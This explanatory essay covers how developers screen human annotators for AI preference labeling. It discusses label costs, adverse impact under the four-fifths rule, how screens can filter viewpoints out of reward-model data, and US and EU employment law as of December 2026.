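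The choice between specialists and generalists also depends on whether the generalists make the same errors. Suppose a specialist costs $150 an hour, the top rate Mercor was advertising for finance experts, and is right 95% of the time. Each of her labels costs ten times as much as a generalist's and carries a little over three times the information. If the generalists' errors are independent, they provide about three times as much information for the same money. But if most of them overlook the same drug interaction, buying more of their labels trains the reward model on the same mistake. The developer should send pairs that involve such interactions to a pharmacist and leave the rest to the generalists.

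## Who is screened out: group differences, viewpoints and law

In the break-even calculations, a rejected applicant is only a testing cost, but rejected applicants may have other things in common besides a low score. The employer may have a legal problem if most of them belong to one ethnic group, and the reward model will learn less of an opinion that most of them hold.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

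A hiring method has adverse impact if it accepts members of one group at a much lower rate than members of another. The usual American check is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer divides each group's acceptance rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

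Suppose 200 White and 100 Black applicants take a trial task, and 70 White and 21 Black applicants pass. The pass rates are 35% and 21%, a ratio of 0.60. For the ratio to reach 0.80, 28 Black applicants would have to pass.

The rule is unreliable when there are few applicants. If only ten Black applicants had taken the trial, two passes would give a ratio of 0.57 and three would give 0.86, so one applicant's result would decide whether the trial met the rule. A low ratio doesn't by itself make a test illegal, because the employer can defend the test as relevant to the job.

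### Score differences by type of test

Sackett and colleagues list the average difference between Black and White test takers for each hiring method, in standard deviations. The last two columns of the table convert these differences into four-fifths ratios, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Method | Difference | Ratio if 35% of White applicants pass | Ratio if 90% of White applicants pass |
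|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Work-sample test | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Only the integrity test meets the four-fifths rule with the stricter pass mark, but everything except the cognitive ability test meets it with the lenient one. A developer that only wants to remove people who don't read the pairs can therefore expect much less adverse impact than one that wants the top third.

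These are averages for American test takers in ordinary jobs, and they don't show what causes the differences. Even on cognitive ability tests, about one in five Black test takers scores above the White average. The figure for job knowledge comes from people who already had jobs, so the difference among applicants could be larger.

A difference in test scores is also larger than the difference in performance it predicts. With a validity of 0.31, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations in ability scores predicts a gap of only about 0.24 in job performance, if the same prediction line holds for both groups. If an employer could hire the best performers directly, the ratio of the two groups' hiring rates would then be about 0.76, compared with 0.34 when hiring on the ability test.

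Work samples were long thought to avoid this problem. Psychologists usually cited a difference of 0.38, so work samples seemed fairly even-handed as well as good predictors. In *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection*, Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2008) found that the old figure was affected by range restriction and included tests that were not work samples. Among job applicants, the difference was 0.73. At the stricter pass mark, this larger difference lowers the expected ratio from 0.63 to 0.38.

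The size of the difference depends on what the work sample measures. Roth and colleagues found an average difference of 0.80 when examiners rated cognitive skills and job knowledge, but between 0.21 and 0.27 for social skills. Comparing two long answers for accuracy is closer to the first kind, so a realistic trial task may not treat groups more evenly than an ability test would. This is an inference from ordinary jobs. On a project that recruits in Kenya, India and the Philippines, the main divide may instead be between people who grew up speaking English and people who learned it at school.

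### The trade-off between validity and diversity

For decades, employers believed they had to choose between predicting performance well and hiring a diverse workforce, because the ability test appeared to have the highest validity but also had the largest score difference between groups. Some employers gave the test less weight than was statistically optimal. Others set a very low pass mark, which removed most of its value as a predictor.

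The lower validity now estimated for ability tests makes it easier to leave them out. Sackett and colleagues combined an ability test with five other methods: a biographical questionnaire, a conscientiousness test, a structured interview, an integrity test and a situational judgment test. Giving the ability test no weight reduced the validity of the combination from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones. Critics who think the revision went too far would expect a larger loss.

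*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* reports that leaving out ability tests substantially reduces adverse impact, but that employers still have to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.80.

Annotator screens benefit less from this than most hiring does. A developer that drops an ability test but keeps a trial task replaces a group difference of 0.79 with one of about 0.67. Adding a structured interview reduces the difference further. If the trial and the interview correlate 0.3 and count equally, the combined difference is 0.56. This is larger than the average of the two, 0.45, because a combined score varies less than its parts do. Adding the interview raises the ratio at the stricter pass mark from 0.42 to 0.49.

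### How a screen can remove a viewpoint

Annotators' judgments become part of the product, so if a screen rejects people with a certain view of what a good answer is, the reward model is never trained on their judgments. A warehouse that rejects good applicants harms them and loses their work, but the parcels are the same whoever packs them.

In a hypothetical trial of 30 pairs, six depend on whether an assistant should add advice to see a doctor. The researchers and 60% of applicants want the advice, and the other 40% don't. All applicants are careful. They choose the answer that fits their own view 90% of the time on those six pairs, and the right answer 90% of the time on the other 24, which nobody disputes. The pass mark is 24 out of 30.

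About 97% of applicants who share the researchers' view will pass, compared with 21% of those who don't. The share of people who disagree with the researchers falls from 40% of applicants to 13% of annotators. On pairs where the choice depends on medical advice, the share of labels favoring the researchers' side rises from 58% to 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two sides from 0.3 points to 1.4.

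The screen is also harder on dissenters than on careless applicants. An applicant who shares the researchers' view but is right only 74% of the time on every kind of pair has the same expected score as a careful dissenter. Yet the careless applicant has a 30% chance of passing and the dissenter only 21%, because the careless applicant's score varies more and is therefore more likely to reach the pass mark.

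A check of pass rates by race or sex could completely miss that a test screens out people with certain views on medical advice, since people in every group disagree about it. Where those views differ by group, the same pass mark also screens out more people from the groups that tend to hold the rejected view.

Developers have published little about who their annotators are, and less about how background affects the labels. Chalkidis collected the published information. On OpenAI's InstructGPT team, 53% of the annotators were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, and three quarters were under 35. For Anthropic's 2022 project, all the annotators were in the United States and 68% were White. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for certain data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference labeling. None of this shows whether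 a different team would have produced different labels.

The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of held-out annotators almost as well as those of the annotators whose data they were trained on. But everyone in that experiment had passed the same screen, so the result can't show what effect the rejected applicants' labels would have had on the model.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. It also found that ordinary ways of collecting preference data fail to capture this variety because the answers people choose between are too similar. Choosing annotators with different views therefore achieves little if both answers in every pair take the same position.

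### When a task needs one standard

A developer can reply that it needs annotators to apply a single rule, not to represent the range of opinion. It has to decide, for example, whether its assistant recommends a doctor, and the model won't learn either rule if the team applies two at once. If half the labels on a question favor one side and half favor the other, the reward model learns to score both sides equally, and the assistant's behavior on that question will depend on incidental details of training.

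That reply is right when annotators stand in for the designers. Coyne would even expect such a team to resemble the designers demographically. Some questions, such as the maximum dose of a drug, also have one correct answer regardless of who asks.

An employer that needs annotators to apply one standard can still hire people who don't already hold it, just as a tax office can employ clerks who apply the tax code without agreeing with it. A trainability test can check whether applicants can learn a rule and apply it.

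The reply also fails when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. Coyne calls it self-defeating to remove annotators from such a task for disagreeing with the designers. If the company then advertises the result as the public's judgment, it appears to shift responsibility for the model's behavior onto people whose views it filtered. Anthropic avoided this filter in 2022. Its researchers banned a few workers for very poor work, but hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

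Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and design each one for its purpose. An annotator could judge an answer's accuracy against a reference and its tone against the company's guide, then give a personal view on whether it is offensive. The developer would check the first two judgments against a key, but not the third.

He also distinguishes a representative team from a diverse one. A developer estimating how many people find a joke offensive needs annotators from each group in proportion to its size. A developer looking for ways an answer could hurt people needs a wide range of annotators, including some from groups too small to appear in a proportional sample.

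### Testing care without testing opinion

Employers can separate care from opinion by having applicants judge the same pair of answers under two opposite rules. The first rule might be to prefer the answer that recommends seeing a doctor, and the second to prefer the answer that doesn't. An applicant who reads the rules and the answers will get both judgments right, whichever rule she agrees with, while one who ignores the rules and follows her own taste will get one right and one wrong, the same score as guessing would produce on average.

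The pairs must be hard enough that applicants have to read them closely. If one answer ends with "please see a doctor", anyone can apply either rule in seconds. A better pair might put the recommendation in the middle of a long paragraph, or have one answer recommend a pharmacist so that the applicant has to check how the rule defines medical advice.

Planted errors also work, because they are wrong whatever the reader's politics. When applicants explain their choice in writing, the scorer can check whether they describe both answers correctly and connect the choice to something in the text, without grading the choice itself.

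A developer may want to include disputed pairs to see what range of views it is recruiting. It can leave them out of the pass score and compare the choices of those who passed with those of all applicants. If 40% of applicants oppose the medical advice but only 25% of the accepted annotators do, the supposedly neutral part of the test may be screening out people who hold that view. With 50 people accepted, that gap is about twice what chance typically produces, so the developer should examine the test items before drawing conclusions.

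None of these designs removes adverse impact. Comprehension tests measure reading and reasoning, where group differences in the United States are large, and they disadvantage people working in a second language. A developer can reduce these effects by setting the pass mark no higher than the work requires and by giving applicants more time if the job has no tight deadline.

### United States law in December 2026

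The main American law on discrimination in hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break it without intending to discriminate. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this liability disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

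A case now has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The Uniform Guidelines set out how employers can prove the second step, mainly through validity studies. They list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with performance, including how the employer measured performance and corrected for range restriction. They list 19 essential items for a test defended as a representative sample of the job, as a trial task might be.

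The federal government now opposes both the guidelines and the theory behind them. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better.

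The opinion reads Title VII narrowly and presumes that aptitude tests are job-related. An employer need only show that a test is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Any alternative an applicant proposes must be just as effective as the test, and a reasonable dispute about its cost or effectiveness defeats the claim. An applicant who proposed dropping an ability test would therefore probably lose, because psychologists still disagree about how much this would reduce the validity of the employer's selection.

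Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, so the legal test for any screen should remain "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The New Haven example shows that the threat of a lawsuit can push an employer toward a bad decision, but an employer with good evidence of validity has much less reason to panic. Annotation companies have published no such evidence.

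Federal agencies have acted on the opinion at different speeds. In July the government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring practices be based on a sound job analysis. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC's published plan was to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

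Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII. Applicants and state agencies could still sue. Employers would lose an officially accepted method of defending a test. Ogletree considers it an open question whether courts will keep using the guidelines' principles, and the firm advises employers to keep their validation records. Some local rules are becoming stricter. New York City, for instance, has enforced a bias audit requirement for automated hiring tools since 2023.

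The EEOC's commissioners also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the collection of employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforces (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal objected that demographic data are used in validation studies, among other things. The loss would be small for annotation, because the reports count employees and most annotators are contractors.

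### Independent contractors

Title VII protects employees and applicants for employment, but not genuinely independent contractors or foreign citizens working outside the United States. Many annotators fall into one of the two excluded groups, so a screen with severe adverse impact may not violate any federal law on disparate impact.

To decide whether an annotator is an employee or a contractor, courts look at how much control the company has over the work, not only at what the contract calls the annotator. Monitoring software and strict time limits, which some of Dzieza's interviewees described, point toward employment, while freedom to choose one's hours and work for competitors points toward contractor status.

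Contractors have some protection. Section 1981, a law from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. But the person suing must prove that the discrimination was intentional, so a low four-fifths ratio is not enough. New York City's human rights law also covers freelancers.

Section 1981 protects people of every race, so a developer that wants a representative team would risk a lawsuit if it turned away contractors because it already had enough people of their race. Safer options are to draw annotators at random from a broad population, or to recruit widely and reweight each group's labels afterward. A developer should still get legal advice on reweighting, since it also involves sorting people by race.

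### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The category includes access to self-employment, so it also covers systems used to hire contractors. An AI interviewer that scores applicants would normally be high-risk. A program that only counts how many answers match a fixed key probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

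Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and document how the system works. Companies that use the systems must tell applicants about them and assign people to oversee them. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so developers should confirm the current date. A separate ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment, which rules out an AI interviewer that grades enthusiasm from a candidate's face or voice.

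The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize paid work through digital platforms and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies to online work done within the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it probably covers many annotation suppliers. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. A directive takes effect mainly through those national laws, so an annotator's legal position will depend on what each country has passed.

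Under the directive, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Even if the worker is genuinely self-employed, a human must make any decision to suspend or close the worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. A supplier therefore could not let software alone remove everyone whose score on gold items fell below a threshold.

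Some protections apply from recruitment. Platforms must tell applicants about automated systems used to select them, and may not use such systems to infer a person's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. In the check on disputed pairs described above, a supplier can therefore compare the overall choices of applicants with those of accepted annotators, but may not use software to label individuals as conservative or liberal based on their choices.

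### Pay for tests and training

Annotators and their employers also argue over who should pay for the time screening takes. If a developer accepts 6% of applicants, a paid 30-item trial costs $375 per accepted annotator, and most of that money goes to people who fail. An unpaid trial shifts the cost to applicants, and people who can't afford to work for nothing may not apply.

In the United States, whether annotators must be paid for time spent on required training and quizzes depends largely on whether they are employees. Federal wage law normally counts required, job-related training as working time for employees, and this would usually include reading a project's guidelines and passing its quiz. Contractors have no federal right to a minimum wage, so their pay for the same hours depends on what they agreed to. Former workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging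 that the companies had misclassified them as contractors and underpaid them.

A test before hiring is different, because the applicant isn't yet an employee. Employers generally don't have to pay for a short skills test that produces nothing they can use. California's labor authorities apply this standard to tryouts, and also require the length to be reasonable. A trial made entirely of old gold items would probably meet the standard. A developer that included new pairs and trained its reward model on the applicant's labels would have a much weaker case for not paying, because it would have received useful work.
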